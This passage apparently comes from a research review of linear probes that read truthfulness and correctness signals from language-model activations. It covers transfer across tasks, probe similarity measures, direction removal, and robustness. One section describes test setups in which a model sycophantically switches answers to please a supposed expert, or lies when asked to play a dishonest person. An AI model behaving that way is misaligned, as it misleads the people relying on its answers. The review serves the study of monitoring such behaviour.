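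Probes also transferred better between datasets with a higher cosine similarity. The correlation was 0.59, so a straight-line fit on the cosine accounts for 35% of the variation (R² = 0.35) in how far transferred probes fell short of probes trained on the target dataset. Azizian and colleagues call the low similarity the cause of the poor transfer, but the correlation leaves most of the variation unexplained. It also rests on only 21 pairs of datasets, each counted twice, once for each direction of transfer.

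Their second piece of geometric evidence comes from sparse probes. To push most weights to exactly zero, they penalised the sum of the absolute weights (an L1 penalty) rather than the squared length of the weight vector. The sparse probes scored about as well as the ordinary ones. For most pairs of tasks, the positions of the probes' nonzero weights overlapped by less than 15%, compared with more than 30% for TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

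A small overlap isn't convincing evidence of separate directions, because activations contain a lot of duplication and a task can have more than one good set of entries. Suppose two entries carry the same signal. A probe can put a weight of 1 on either entry, or 0.5 on both, and produce the same scores. The L1 penalty is 1 in all three cases, so small differences in the training sample determine which entry gets the weight. Two sparse probes trained on different halves of TriviaQA might not overlap much either. Azizian and colleagues don't report that comparison, so it's hard to say how low 15% is.

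They also plotted the activations and found that most tasks form separate clusters. Within each cluster, right and wrong answers also differ, but this distinction is secondary. The clustering matters more for a probe's cut-off than for its direction, because two clusters can lie far apart even when the direction from wrong to right answers is the same in both.

### Training on several tasks at once

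If tasks share a direction, training on several of them should help a probe find it. Azizian and colleagues trained linear probes on six of their datasets and tested them on the seventh. These probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh dataset itself. A classifier with 16 small nonlinear networks and a gate that chooses between them only matched the linear probe trained on the same six datasets, even when the researchers used the seventh dataset to choose the classifier's settings.

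They then tested whether the direction for the seventh dataset could be a weighted sum of the other six. They used labels from the seventh dataset to find the best sum, but it also performed worse than a probe trained on that dataset. So at least part of the signal in the seventh dataset lies outside the space that the other six directions span.

The last comparison by Azizian and colleagues seems to me to suggest that the directions overlap. A single probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as a probe made by adding the weight vectors of the seven specialised probes, and both were only slightly worse than the specialised probes themselves. They read the success of addition as a sign that the directions are at right angles, because they expect overlapping directions to interfere. But directions interfere only if they point in partly opposite ways, and adding seven copies of the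 same direction gives that direction again.

If activations varied equally in every direction, adding task directions that are at right angles to each other would lower AUROC substantially. The sum of seven such directions of equal length has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{7}$, or about 0.38, with each of them. On a task where the best probe has an AUROC of 0.80, the sum would score only about 0.62. If the sum instead scores only slightly below the best probe, this suggests that either the directions overlap or each task's activations vary little along the other tasks' directions.

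Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, used a much more varied mixture of datasets and reached a more optimistic conclusion. (The hyperplane is the flat boundary a linear probe draws between "true" and "false".) They sorted 49 datasets into 17 kinds of task, trained probes on 14 kinds (41 datasets) and tested them on the other three: short-answer questions, summaries and sentence completion.

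Their probes read the outputs of attention heads, the parts of each layer that move information between tokens, instead of the residual stream. For Llama-2-7B-chat, the procedure was as follows:

1. Train a preliminary probe on each of the model's 1,024 attention heads, using all the training datasets together.
2. For each training dataset, find the one or two heads whose probes are most accurate on held-out examples.
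3. Join the outputs of all the chosen heads into one long vector.
4. Fit a linear probe to that vector.

The table gives average accuracy in percent on the eight test datasets. TruthfulQA, in the first row, is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of means |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA only | 54.4 | 50.7 |
| 41 datasets from other kinds of task | 69.2 | 70.5 |
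| The 41, plus other datasets of the same kind as the test set | 71.4 | 69.5 |
| All datasets, including the test set's own training examples | 79.1 | 71.6 |

Training a probe on 41 datasets instead of one improved its accuracy by 15 to 20 points. Variety matters more than the amount of data, because ten examples per dataset worked about as well as 800. For comparison, asking the model whether each answer was right gave 64.8% accuracy.

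The results were similar for two other models, though the probe's advantage over asking the model varied. The difference-of-means probe reached 77.1% on Mistral-7B, compared with 59.1% for asking, and 73.9% on Llama-2-13B-chat, compared with 72.7% for asking.

Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-chat to judge answers, using the same training data. The original logistic regression probe, applied without retraining, was 75.2% accurate on the fine-tuned model, up from 69.2% before fine-tuning. The fine-tuning seems to have widened the gap between true and false along a direction that was already there.

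This is evidence of transfer to unseen tasks, but the test was easier than it looks. The models didn't write the answers. Most right answers came from the datasets, and the wrong ones were other multiple-choice options or text produced by GPT-4 or a simple substitution rule. A probe could therefore transfer partly by detecting how GPT-4 writes plausible falsehoods. That can't explain all of the transfer, because the difference-of-means probe reached 82.6% on the science questions in SciQ, where the wrong answers come from the dataset. But two of the eight test sets, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, aren't fully unseen, because the training data includes versions of both with the answers rewritten as full sentences.

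The "universal" boundary also combines dozens of heads rather than using one direction in the residual stream. The selection step picks the best heads for each dataset, so different parts of the vector may serve different tasks. Arithmetic appears only among the training tasks, so the experiment doesn't test whether a probe trained on varied tasks would work on mathematics it wasn't trained on.

### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

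Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* that a model contains some directions that track truth in every domain, some that track it in only one, and others in between. A probe trained on one domain picks up a mixture of these. If so, a model could contain both general and domain-specific directions whether the probe transfers well or poorly.

They built datasets for five types of truth: fictional ("Peter Pan can fly"), logical ("99 < 100"), empirical ("Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes"), definitional and ethical. The first four have about 1,200 statements each. The ethical dataset has 4,000 examples, in which the model's reply classifies a described action as wrong or not. They averaged Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct's activations at layer 33 of 80 over the tokens of each reply, and fitted a logistic regression to the averages.

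Probes trained on any one of the five types of statement worked well on the other four. For example, the probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical ones. These scores are slightly inflated because Ying and colleagues chose the layer and kind of probe that transferred best between types.

The word "not" might inflate these scores. Gemini 3 Pro wrote the true statements for all but the ethical set and then turned them into false ones, sometimes by inserting "not", so a probe that treats "not" as a sign of falsehood would transfer between these types. But if a third of the false statements contained "not" and none of the true ones did, this cue would give an AUROC of only 0.67, so it can't produce 0.99 by itself.

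The same probes failed to detect two kinds of lie, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In the first, sycophantic lying, the model answers a multiple-choice science question and later gets the question again with a message from a supposed expert who prefers a different option. Ying and colleagues count a switch to the expert's option as a lie. The honest examples use the same question and expert, but the expert prefers the model's original answer.

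A model that switches its answer to agree with a Stanford physics professor may not be lying. It may have changed its estimate of which answer is right, and the model switched more often when it had been less confident. If it no longer represents its new answer as false, a truth probe shouldn't flag it. A probe trained on these examples still scores above 0.95, but it may be detecting whether the expert disagrees with the model's original answer.

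The second kind is expectation-inverted lying. The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so the true statements that follow count as lies and the false ones as honest. A probe trained on these examples scored about 0.28 on the five types of truth. Reversing its output would raise the score to about 0.72, so the probe does respond to ordinary truth, but with the opposite sign. The labels partly explain this failure.

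Ying and colleagues then trained one probe on all the domains together. It worked well on every domain, roughly matching the best individual probes. They conclude that general directions exist even though training on a single domain doesn't find them. But this probe has to score true statements as honest after an ordinary prompt and as dishonest after the inverted one, so it must be detecting something closer to whether the statement fits what the prompt asked for than to truth alone.

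### A similarity weighted by the data

Ying and colleagues also argue that ordinary cosine similarity is the wrong way to compare probes, because it treats every direction in activation space as equally important. Llama-3.3-70B's activations have 8,192 coordinates, but nearly all the variation in their data lies along fewer than 100 directions. Two probes' weights can differ greatly in the remaining directions without affecting their scores.

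Their alternative is Mahalanobis cosine similarity,

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A, w_B) = \frac{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B}},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the activations on the test data. Its diagonal contains the variance of each entry, and the other cells show how pairs of entries vary together.

Suppose activations have two unrelated entries with variances of 100 and 1, and the two probe directions are (1, 1) and (1, −1). Their ordinary cosine is 0, because 1 × 1 + 1 × (−1) = 0. The weighted version multiplies each product by that entry's variance:

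$$\cos_\Sigma = \frac{100 \times 1 + 1 \times (-1)}{\sqrt{100 + 1}\,\sqrt{100 + 1}} = \frac{99}{101} \approx 0.98$$

Two probes with directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are at right angles, but they rank almost all activations the same way because the second entry, the only one they weight differently, hardly varies. For example, an activation at (20, 1) scores 21 on the first probe and 19 on the second, and an activation at (−10, 0.5) scores −9.5 and −10.5.

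Two directions can also have a high ordinary cosine but a weighted similarity of 0. For example, the cosine of (10, 1) and (10, −1) is 0.98, but their weighted similarity is 0 if the variances along the first and second axes are 1 and 100.

Across the pairs of domains, the weighted similarity between the transferred probe and one trained on the target domain fits the transferred probe's AUROC with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for ordinary cosine similarity. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the R² was always above 0.95 for the weighted similarity and ranged from 0.01 to 0.55 for the ordinary one.

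Mahalanobis cosine similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data, which makes this close fit less surprising. Probe A gives an activation $h$ the score $w_A \cdot h$, and probe B gives it $w_B \cdot h$. Over the test data, these scores have covariance $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_B$ and variances $w_A^\top \Sigma\, w_A$ and $w_B^\top \Sigma\, w_B$. The target-trained probes in this experiment are nearly perfect, so their scores closely follow the true labels. A probe must therefore rank the examples well if its scores correlate strongly with theirs, and backwards if the correlation is negative.

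The measure explains why a probe transfers, but we can't use it to forecast transfer to a new task. Computing it requires a probe trained on the new task, and the labelled examples needed to train that probe could be used to measure the old probe's AUROC directly. The fit would probably also be looser on a task like GSM8K, because when even the target-trained probe is weak, two probes can agree closely and both rank the examples poorly.

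Ying and colleagues suggest that the modest correlation in the earlier study results from a poor choice of metric. That seems likely, and it would explain why adding supposedly orthogonal directions together reduced performance so little. But they didn't recompute the similarity for those probes. More importantly, Azizian and colleagues measured the drops in AUROC directly, so those drops don't depend on how the angle between directions is measured.

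### Removing directions from the activations

To show that general and specific directions exist side by side, Ying and colleagues removed some of them and looked at what was left. Their first method builds on iterative nullspace projection. It trains a probe, removes the component of every activation along the probe direction,

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w,$$

and trains a new probe on the result. The new probe can't use the old direction, so it has to find another one at right angles to it.

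They first did this with all the domains together and extracted five general directions. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 85% on logical statements to 100% on a test where the model lies about insider trading, and the others also worked across domains. They then removed directions that only some of the domains share. Finally, they trained a separate probe on each domain. These probes were still accurate on their own domain but mostly close to chance on the others.

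A single truth direction would not leave five usable directions at right angles to each other, so the model must represent the information redundantly. The domain-specific directions are harder to interpret because they could reflect either a specific kind of truth or a quirk of one dataset's wording. The same is true of the city-only signal that Bürger and colleagues found after removing their two truth directions.

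The second experiment used LEACE (least-squares concept erasure), a method that changes activations as little as possible while making a chosen label undetectable to any linear probe. Ying and colleagues erased one type of truth at a time and retrained all the probes.

Partial overlap, with some directions common to several types but not to all, fits the results much better than either a single shared direction or entirely separate ones, at least for short statements in this model. After empirical truth was erased, probes trained on the other four types still worked perfectly on their own type. If all five types shared one direction and nothing else, the erasure would have made those four undetectable as well. However, some of the probes no longer transferred to domains where they had worked before, while continuing to work on others, which would not have happened if the types were entirely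 separate.

### Steering the model

A probe direction may track truth without affecting what the model says. To test for an effect, Ying and colleagues added multiples of general and domain-specific directions from Llama-3.1-8B to the output of one part of the model's layer 15. On 1,024 factual questions, they measured how much this changed the difference in log-probability between the correct answer and a wrong answer of the same type, such as another person's name.

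The domain-specific directions increased the difference by 0.05 on average, raising the ratio of the correct answer's probability to the wrong one's by about 5%. The general direction reduced the difference by 0.07, lowering the ratio by about 7%. The effects were larger when the model already strongly favoured the correct answer and close to zero when it favoured the wrong one, so steering changed the model's confidence but rarely, if ever, corrected its mistakes.

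Ying and colleagues conclude that general directions may be good enough for monitoring a model, but that changing its behaviour requires specific ones. However, their test favours the specific directions, because all the questions are about facts and many of the domain-specific directions come from datasets of facts. The direction specific to sycophancy did more damage than the general one, which suggests that matching the questions matters more than being specific. The effects are also small enough that a comparison with random directions of the same length would be useful, but the paper doesn't report one.

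### What remains in dispute

The two sides agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. Both find that probes trained on one task often miss a signal in another, and that one linear probe can work on many tasks if its training data includes all of them. They disagree about what such a probe detects.

If the training tasks are easy, a probe can work on all of them without a common signal, by adding up unrelated ones. If seven tasks again have directions at right angles, but the averages for true and false examples in each task are eight standard deviations apart, the sum of the seven directions still has an AUROC of 0.98 on every task. Ying and colleagues raise this possibility as one reason why their general direction might fail to steer the model. Their stronger evidence for shared directions is the transfer between the five types of truth, where the probe was trained without examples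 from the target type.

For the same reason, their all-domain probe's success on the two kinds of lie isn't transfer. Its training data included labelled examples of both, and probes trained without such examples were near chance. Anyone who wants to use a probe on a new task needs to know how well it works without training examples from that task. In such tests, Azizian and colleagues found substantial drops in performance with six training datasets, and Liu and colleagues found moderate success with 41.

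The studies also used different materials. The evidence for shared directions comes mostly from short statements or supplied answers, whereas Azizian and colleagues and Orgad and colleagues used answers that the models generated themselves, including answers to mathematics problems. A model can classify "99 < 90" as false almost immediately, but a mistake in a word problem may depend on one step in the middle of the solution. Success on short statements or supplied answers is therefore weak evidence of success on generated ones.

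Partial overlap seems the most likely answer for the model's own solutions too. If each task had an entirely separate direction, it would be hard to explain why trivia-trained probes did well on plain arithmetic, or why a probe trained on logic problems did nearly as well on MATH as one trained on GSM8K. The failures on biology and word problems are just as hard to explain if all tasks share a single direction. It is still unclear how much of the overlap a probe could use on an unseen task. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, accuracy generally kept rising as they added more kinds of training task, so the six datasets in the less successful experiment may have been too few.

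## Whether a probe reads the model's own knowledge or the difficulty of the question

A probe can predict whether a model will answer correctly without detecting anything specific to that model. For example, it may detect how familiar a name is, and a question about an obscure person is hard for nearly every model.

Activations contain information about difficulty. *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are* (2025) trains linear probes to predict human difficulty ratings for AMC competition problems, and the best probe's predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with those ratings. On GSM8K, where the ratings come from other language models' attempts, the best correlation is 0.58. Lugoloobi and colleagues distinguish human difficulty from the chance that a particular model solves the problem. Problems that people find hard are usually hard for models too, so a high AUROC doesn't show whether a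 probe tracks general difficulty or that model's own chance of success.

### How much the question gives away

One way to separate the two is to test how well the question's text predicts success, as Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues did with their assessor. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, used sBERT, a text model with only 22.7 million parameters, too few to store many facts. They trained a classifier on sBERT's embedding of each question to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer correctly. The classifier's AUROC was between 0.67 and 0.83 on six factual datasets.

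Seo and colleagues describe several shortcuts that make this possible. A model may be strong in some subjects and weak in others, so the subject alone predicts success. Even a guess has a good chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. Some answer keys are incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, the model gets no credit for another correct answer. A classifier can learn which kinds of question tend to have incomplete keys.

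On ParaRel, a set of short factual questions, the text classifier scored 0.83 and a probe on Llama's activations scored 0.89. When Seo and colleagues split the data so that no subject appeared in both training and test questions, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.70. They attribute the difference between the probe's score and the text classifier's, 0.06 on the first split and 0.13 on the second, to the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They conclude that this awareness contributes something, but much less than earlier work suggested.

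Subtraction is a rough method because AUROC scores aren't additive. The choice of text model is a bigger problem. A model as small as sBERT may not encode how famous a person is, for example, while any large language model would. The remainder could therefore include general knowledge about the question that is unrelated to Llama's own abilities. A fairer comparison needs a second model that contains about as much knowledge as Llama.

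### Using another model to predict success

To distinguish a model's own knowledge from the difficulty of the question, researchers compare two probes that predict whether model A will answer correctly. A self-probe is trained on A's activations, and an external probe is trained on the activations of another model, B, given the same questions. Both use A's results as labels. Training an external probe differs from training a probe on A's activations and then applying it to B's. If the external probe does as well as the self-probe, there is no sign that A's activations contain information about its success that B's lack.

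Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) made a similar comparison in *Generalized Correctness Models*, but they fine-tuned entire language models instead of training probes. The table shows the AUROC on MMLU when the predictor receives only the question.

| Predictor | Predicting Qwen2.5-72B | Predicting Llama3-70B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.763 | 0.753 |
| Llama3-70B | 0.732 | 0.747 |

Qwen is slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama will answer correctly. The gap widens when the predictors also see Llama's answer, with Qwen scoring 0.875 and Llama 0.788, presumably because Qwen can answer more of the questions correctly. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. They also trained a single Qwen3-8B on the results of eight models. It predicted the success of Phi-3-mini, which wasn't among the eight, with an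 AUROC of 0.876, compared with 0.853 for a version trained on Phi-3-mini's own results.

These scores are consistent with each model having a small private signal that helps it predict its own success. Qwen predicts both models better than Llama does, but it leads by 0.031 when predicting its own success and by only 0.006 when predicting Llama's. The same calculation on two pairs of smaller models gives differences of 0.018 and 0.010 in the same direction. With about 3,500 test questions, differences this small could easily be due to chance.

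### How agreement hides a private signal

*Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) argues that a comparison on all questions can miss a private signal because models tend to answer the same questions correctly. The researchers tested Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three factual datasets (Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA) and two mathematics datasets (MATH and GSM1K, a set of about 1,000 grade-school word problems). They left out HotpotQA's supporting documents so that the models had to answer from memory. On the mathematics problems, the models could write up to 2,048 tokens of working.

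Their main probes are logistic regressions on the last token of the question, at every fifth layer. They use each model in turn as the target and as a source for external probes, with an 8-billion-parameter text embedding model as an additional source. On average, two models are either both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions and 75% of the mathematics problems.

An invented example with ten questions shows why this matters. The aim is to predict model A's success.

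| Question | A right? | B right? | Self-probe (A's activations) | External probe (B's activations) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | yes | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 3 | yes | yes | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 4 | yes | yes | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| 5 | yes | no | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 6 | no | yes | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 7 | no | no | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 8 | no | no | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 9 | no | no | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| 10 | no | no | 0.1 | 0.1 |

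Pairing each question A gets right with each one it gets wrong gives 25 pairs. The self-probe puts one pair in the wrong order (questions 4 and 7), and the external probe does the same with a different pair (5 and 6). Both have an AUROC of 0.96, so A seems to have no private signal. But the models disagree on questions 5 and 6, and there the self-probe gets the order right while the external probe gets it wrong.

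The external probe makes this mistake because it partly tracks whether B is right. Doing so helps on the eight questions where the models agree, so training reinforces it. Ashuach and colleagues therefore train on all questions but test only on those where exactly one of the two models is right. They don't train on these questions alone, because A's label there is always the opposite of B's, and the external probe could learn to predict whether B is right and reverse the prediction.

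Testing on disagreements also removes much of the effect of difficulty. Suppose models A and B have abilities $a$ and $b$, and answer a question of difficulty $d$ correctly with probabilities $\sigma(a-d)$ and $\sigma(b-d)$, independently of each other. This is the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. Because $\sigma(x)/(1-\sigma(x)) = e^x$,

$$\frac{P(\text{only A right})}{P(\text{only B right})} = \frac{\sigma(a-d)\,(1-\sigma(b-d))}{\sigma(b-d)\,(1-\sigma(a-d))} = e^{a-b}.$$

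The difficulty cancels, so a probe that detects only difficulty would score 0.5 on the disagreements. But models have different strengths, and a probe could beat 0.5 by detecting, say, that a question is about a subject model A handles unusually well. An external probe can detect the subject too, so the comparison is still necessary.

### A small gap on facts and none on mathematics

The table gives the gap between the self-probe's AUROC and that of the best external probe, using the best layer. Each cell shows the gap on the full test set, then on disagreements. An asterisk marks a statistically significant gap.

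| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH | GSM1K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.011 / 0.056* | 0.031* / 0.081* | 0.024* / 0.035* | −0.004 / 0.005 | −0.028 / −0.145 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.011 / 0.065* | −0.007 / 0.030* | −0.012 / 0.042* | −0.010 / −0.007 | −0.009 / −0.090 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.009 / 0.033 | −0.005 / 0.039* | 0.000 / 0.031* | 0.004 / 0.011 | −0.029 / −0.096 |
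| Qwen3-32B | −0.005 / 0.005 | 0.001 / 0.012 | −0.003 / 0.045* | −0.016 / 0.001 | −0.018 / 0.015 |

On the full test sets, only Gemma has a significant gap. Its activations are usually also the best at predicting the other models' success, so they may just represent questions better.

On factual disagreements, the self-probe nearly always does better. The scores in the table come from a follow-up that added Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as a source of external probes for the smaller models. In the main experiment, which did not include Qwen3-32B, the self-probe's advantage was significant for all three models on all three factual datasets. Small nonlinear probes gave the same result.

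Ashuach and colleagues report a factual gap of about 5% of the headroom, which is the distance between the external probe's AUROC and a perfect 1.0. If the external probe scores 0.50, a 5% gain takes the self-probe to only 0.525. The follow-up gives each gap both as a difference and as a share of headroom, so we can calculate the scores. On factual disagreements, the self-probes of the three smaller models score only about 0.50 to 0.57 averaged over layers and about 0.53 to 0.59 at the best layer, so any private signal they pick up is weak.

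The gap also can't simply be attributed to the target model. In the invented example, the external probe fails on questions 5 and 6 because B's private signal points the wrong way, so a gap could appear even if only B had a private signal. For Llama on TriviaQA, the layer-averaged scores are about 0.50 for the self-probe and 0.49 for the external probe, which is little evidence that Llama's own activations help. The gap still suggests that some of these models have private signals, but not that each one does.

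An earlier experiment by Kadavath and colleagues partly avoids this problem. They took two models, A and B, with the same architecture but different training data, and fine-tuned each to predict its own success on trivia questions. A's average prediction was 0.46 on the questions only A answered correctly and 0.41 on those only B answered correctly. B's averages on the same two groups were 0.41 and 0.48. If one group were easier, both models should have given it the higher score. But each model could have learned which subjects it is good at, and another model could learn that too. When they trained each model to predict the other's success, B predicted A's success as well as A did (both 0.863), but A predicted B's less well than B did (0.846 against 0.872).

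On MATH, there is no sign of a private signal, although each pair of models disagrees on at least 2,500 problems. Working back again from the layer-averaged scores gives an AUROC of about 0.67 for the best external probe for Gemma on these problems. So something about a problem often indicates which of the two models will solve it, but Gemma's own activations predict this no better than another model's.

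On GSM1K, the external probes seem to do much better than the self-probes of the three smaller models. But each pair of these models disagrees on only 142 to 216 problems, so each AUROC is uncertain by roughly ±0.08 to 0.10. Picking the best of several external probes also biases the comparison in their favour. It's safer to conclude that there is no evidence of a private signal than that other models' activations are more informative.

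Averaged over layers, Qwen3-32B's self-probe has a significant advantage on disagreements in TriviaQA (0.022) and HotpotQA (0.015), but not in Mintaka. At the best layer, only the HotpotQA advantage is marked as significant, although the paper's text also describes the TriviaQA advantage as significant. The private signal may therefore persist in larger models, but results from one 32-billion-parameter model are weak evidence.

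### What the factual signal might be

On factual disagreements, the gap is close to zero in early layers, becomes reliably positive between a quarter and two-fifths of the way up the model, and then grows. Ashuach and colleagues think this reflects the model retrieving facts from memory, since different models have learned different facts. On MATH, the gap stays near zero at every depth.

They also tested how much of the ordinary correctness signal comes from names and nouns. They reduced each question to a sentence of the form "This text discusses X, Y and Z", gave it to the model, and trained a probe to predict whether the model would answer the original question correctly. The new probe's gain over chance (AUROC above 0.5) was 54% of the original probe's on Mintaka, 75% on TriviaQA, 74% on HotpotQA and 76% on MATH, but it performed at chance on GSM1K.

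The explanation probably differs between datasets. In a MATH problem, a word such as "eigenvalue" reveals the topic and therefore something about the difficulty, whereas "savings account" in a word problem reveals little about how many steps the problem needs. In factual questions, a name can be obscure in general or unfamiliar to just one model, and only the second would give that model a private signal. Repeating the test on the disagreements would help separate these possibilities, but the reported scores are for ordinary test sets.

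Even a private signal might not indicate whether the answer is right. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, by Cheang, Chan and colleagues, argues that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject. A model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago might say he was born there, which is wrong even though the model is recalling something real about him.

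To find such errors, they blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the last token and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they classed the error as associated with the subject. They classed the other errors as unassociated, such as when the model invents a birthplace for someone it knows nothing about. Of Llama-3-8B's 8,787 errors, 16% were associated. The table gives the AUROC for separating each kind of error from correct answers.

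| Method | Llama, unassociated | Llama, associated | Mistral, unassociated | Mistral, associated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.92 | 0.63 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.46 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.87 | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.52 |

The probe does much worse on associated errors, which supports the idea that it mostly detects recall. An evaluation on a random sample would largely miss this weakness because most errors are unassociated. But the title slightly overstates the doubt. The probe is still well above chance on associated errors, where popularity and answer probability are useless, so it must detect something more than how well known the subject is.

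### Which doubts survive the disagreement test

Xiao and colleagues claim that models have little privileged information. This holds up well on full test sets and in mathematics, but saying that models have none would be too strong for factual questions. Xiao and colleagues mainly used MMLU, which mixes recall with reasoning, and they didn't test disagreements separately.

Seo and colleagues' warning about shortcuts also still holds, and they may even have overestimated how much their probe detects beyond those shortcuts. On Mintaka, their probe for Llama-3-8B scored 0.77 and the small text model 0.67, a difference of 0.10. When Ashuach and colleagues compared the similar Llama-3.1-8B with other large models on the full Mintaka test set, the layer-averaged difference was 0.002. The studies used different kinds of probe, but much of the 0.10 probably came from general knowledge that the small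 text model lacked.

The disagreement test doesn't challenge the main argument of Cheang and colleagues. A model that recalls a fact will often be right where another model is wrong, so a probe that detects recall would pass the test without detecting truth. The test would be more informative if it used only questions where the target model shows strong recall. If the self-probe still beat the external probe on those questions, familiarity would be a much less plausible explanation for its advantage.

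These results fit the idea that trivia-trained probes fail on word problems because they partly detect whether the model remembers something about a name. A mathematics probe may instead detect the type of problem, which other models can recognise equally well. The two probes could therefore be measuring different things, even though both use the labels "correct" and "incorrect". If so, low transfer between them doesn't show that the model represents its own correctness separately for facts and for mathematics, because it may not represent it for either.

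Good transfer is ambiguous for a similar reason. Some questions are harder than others in every kind of task, so a probe that detects general difficulty might transfer better than one that detects a model's private knowledge. Researchers who want to claim that a transferable probe detects self-knowledge should therefore test an external probe on the same transfer. The distinction matters less to someone who only wants to predict mistakes. An external probe could even help predict the mistakes of a model whose activations are unavailable, if enough of its answers have been labelled.

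The mathematics result applies only before the model starts to write, so a private signal could still appear during the solution.

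## Changes in wording, format and conditions of use

The same fact can appear in clean prose, with typing errors, in another language or halfway through a long conversation. These differences change the activations even when the model and the subject stay the same, so a probe may fail on facts it handled well before.

### Typos, unusual word order and translation

Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, tested whether probes can still tell true statements from false ones when the statements look less like a model's training text. They added one to five typos, inserted stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They used Azaria and Mitchell's sentences and three sets of questions with an answer attached, including MMLU, and tested ten models with 1 to 70 billion parameters.

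A new probe was trained on each altered version of the data, so all the results are target-trained scores. A drop means that the probe detects less signal in the altered text.

In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, probes have an AUROC of at least 0.96 on the original sentences. The AUROC falls as the altered text becomes less likely under the model. Haller and colleagues measure how unlikely a text is with perplexity, the inverse of the typical probability that the model gives each token. If every token had a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity would be 10. They show the AUROC after each alteration only in charts, and summarise the decline as the slope of AUROC against average perplexity. For the nonlinear probe, the slope is −0.43 on the simple sentences and −1.76 on MMLU.

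The size of the drop is hard to judge from these slopes. Haller and colleagues call them standardised, but a fully standardised slope with one predictor equals the correlation and can't go below −1, and Llama-3.1-70B has a slope of −5.30 on MMLU. If perplexity is still in its original units, a large model may have a steep slope partly because its perplexity rises less on altered text for the same drop in AUROC. The finding that the largest model is the least robust is therefore uncertain.

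A flat slope can also mislead, because a probe that starts near chance has little room to get worse. Gemma-3-4B looks the most robust because its linear probe has a slope of 0.00 on all four datasets, but a probe stuck at chance would produce the same result. Haller and colleagues excluded Llama-3.2-1B from their comparison of model sizes because its probe starts at only 0.59. The same problem affects their comparison of MMLU topics, where the virology probe has a slope of only −0.05 but also starts at 0.59.

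Still, AUROC clearly declines in most of the models, and the cause is uncertain. Several typos in a short sentence can damage the names and numbers that determine whether it's true. The choice of layer may also matter, because Haller and colleagues chose it using the original text and kept it for the altered text. Unfamiliar wording can't be the whole explanation, since translation lowered AUROC sharply without a measurable rise in perplexity. Negation didn't hurt performance once they retrained the probe, which suggests that earlier failures on negated sentences came from the old probes.

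The decline was about as steep on MMLU questions that Llama-3.1-8B answers correctly (−0.67) as on all of them (−0.53). Haller and colleagues conclude that the model's knowledge itself is brittle. However, they checked its answers only on the original wording. If the model also gets the altered questions wrong, the probe may accurately reflect what the model can work out from damaged text.

### A false statement early in a conversation

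A conversation may continue after a false statement. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025), in *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, turned 5,202 true and false statements into short conversations in three formats, each ending with the assistant's true or false claim. They also made longer versions that continue with unrelated small talk. Their probes read the activations at the last token of each conversation in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Ministral-8B.

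Probes trained on bare statements transferred well to the short conversations but very poorly to the longer ones. Training on a short conversation format instead didn't solve the problem. Ichmoukhamedov and Martens report the accuracies only in charts, which show the same pattern in both models.

Before training and testing, the researchers subtracted the average activation for each format and topic, which removes any shift that all the examples share. A misplaced cut-off therefore can't explain these failures. The direction that separates true from false at the end of a short conversation must separate them poorly after the small talk.

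Their remedy is to end every conversation, in training and testing, with a fixed instruction to check the conversation for truth and lies. This greatly improved transfer to the longer conversations but slightly lowered accuracy on some of the short ones. A control instruction to count letters also helped, but less. So part of the improvement comes from ending every input with the same words, and part from the instruction to check for truth.

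This fits Poulis and colleagues' finding that asking the model for a judgement changes the probe direction. The extra instruction also makes the probe a less passive measurement, because the model has to process it. Reading the activation at the false claim might avoid this, but a monitor would first have to find the claim.

### Irrelevant sentences before a statement

Text before a statement can also change a probe's score, and it should when it affects how likely the statement is to be true. For example, "The children are wet" becomes more likely after "Four children are playing in some water". Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, compared the effects of relevant sentences like this one and irrelevant ones.

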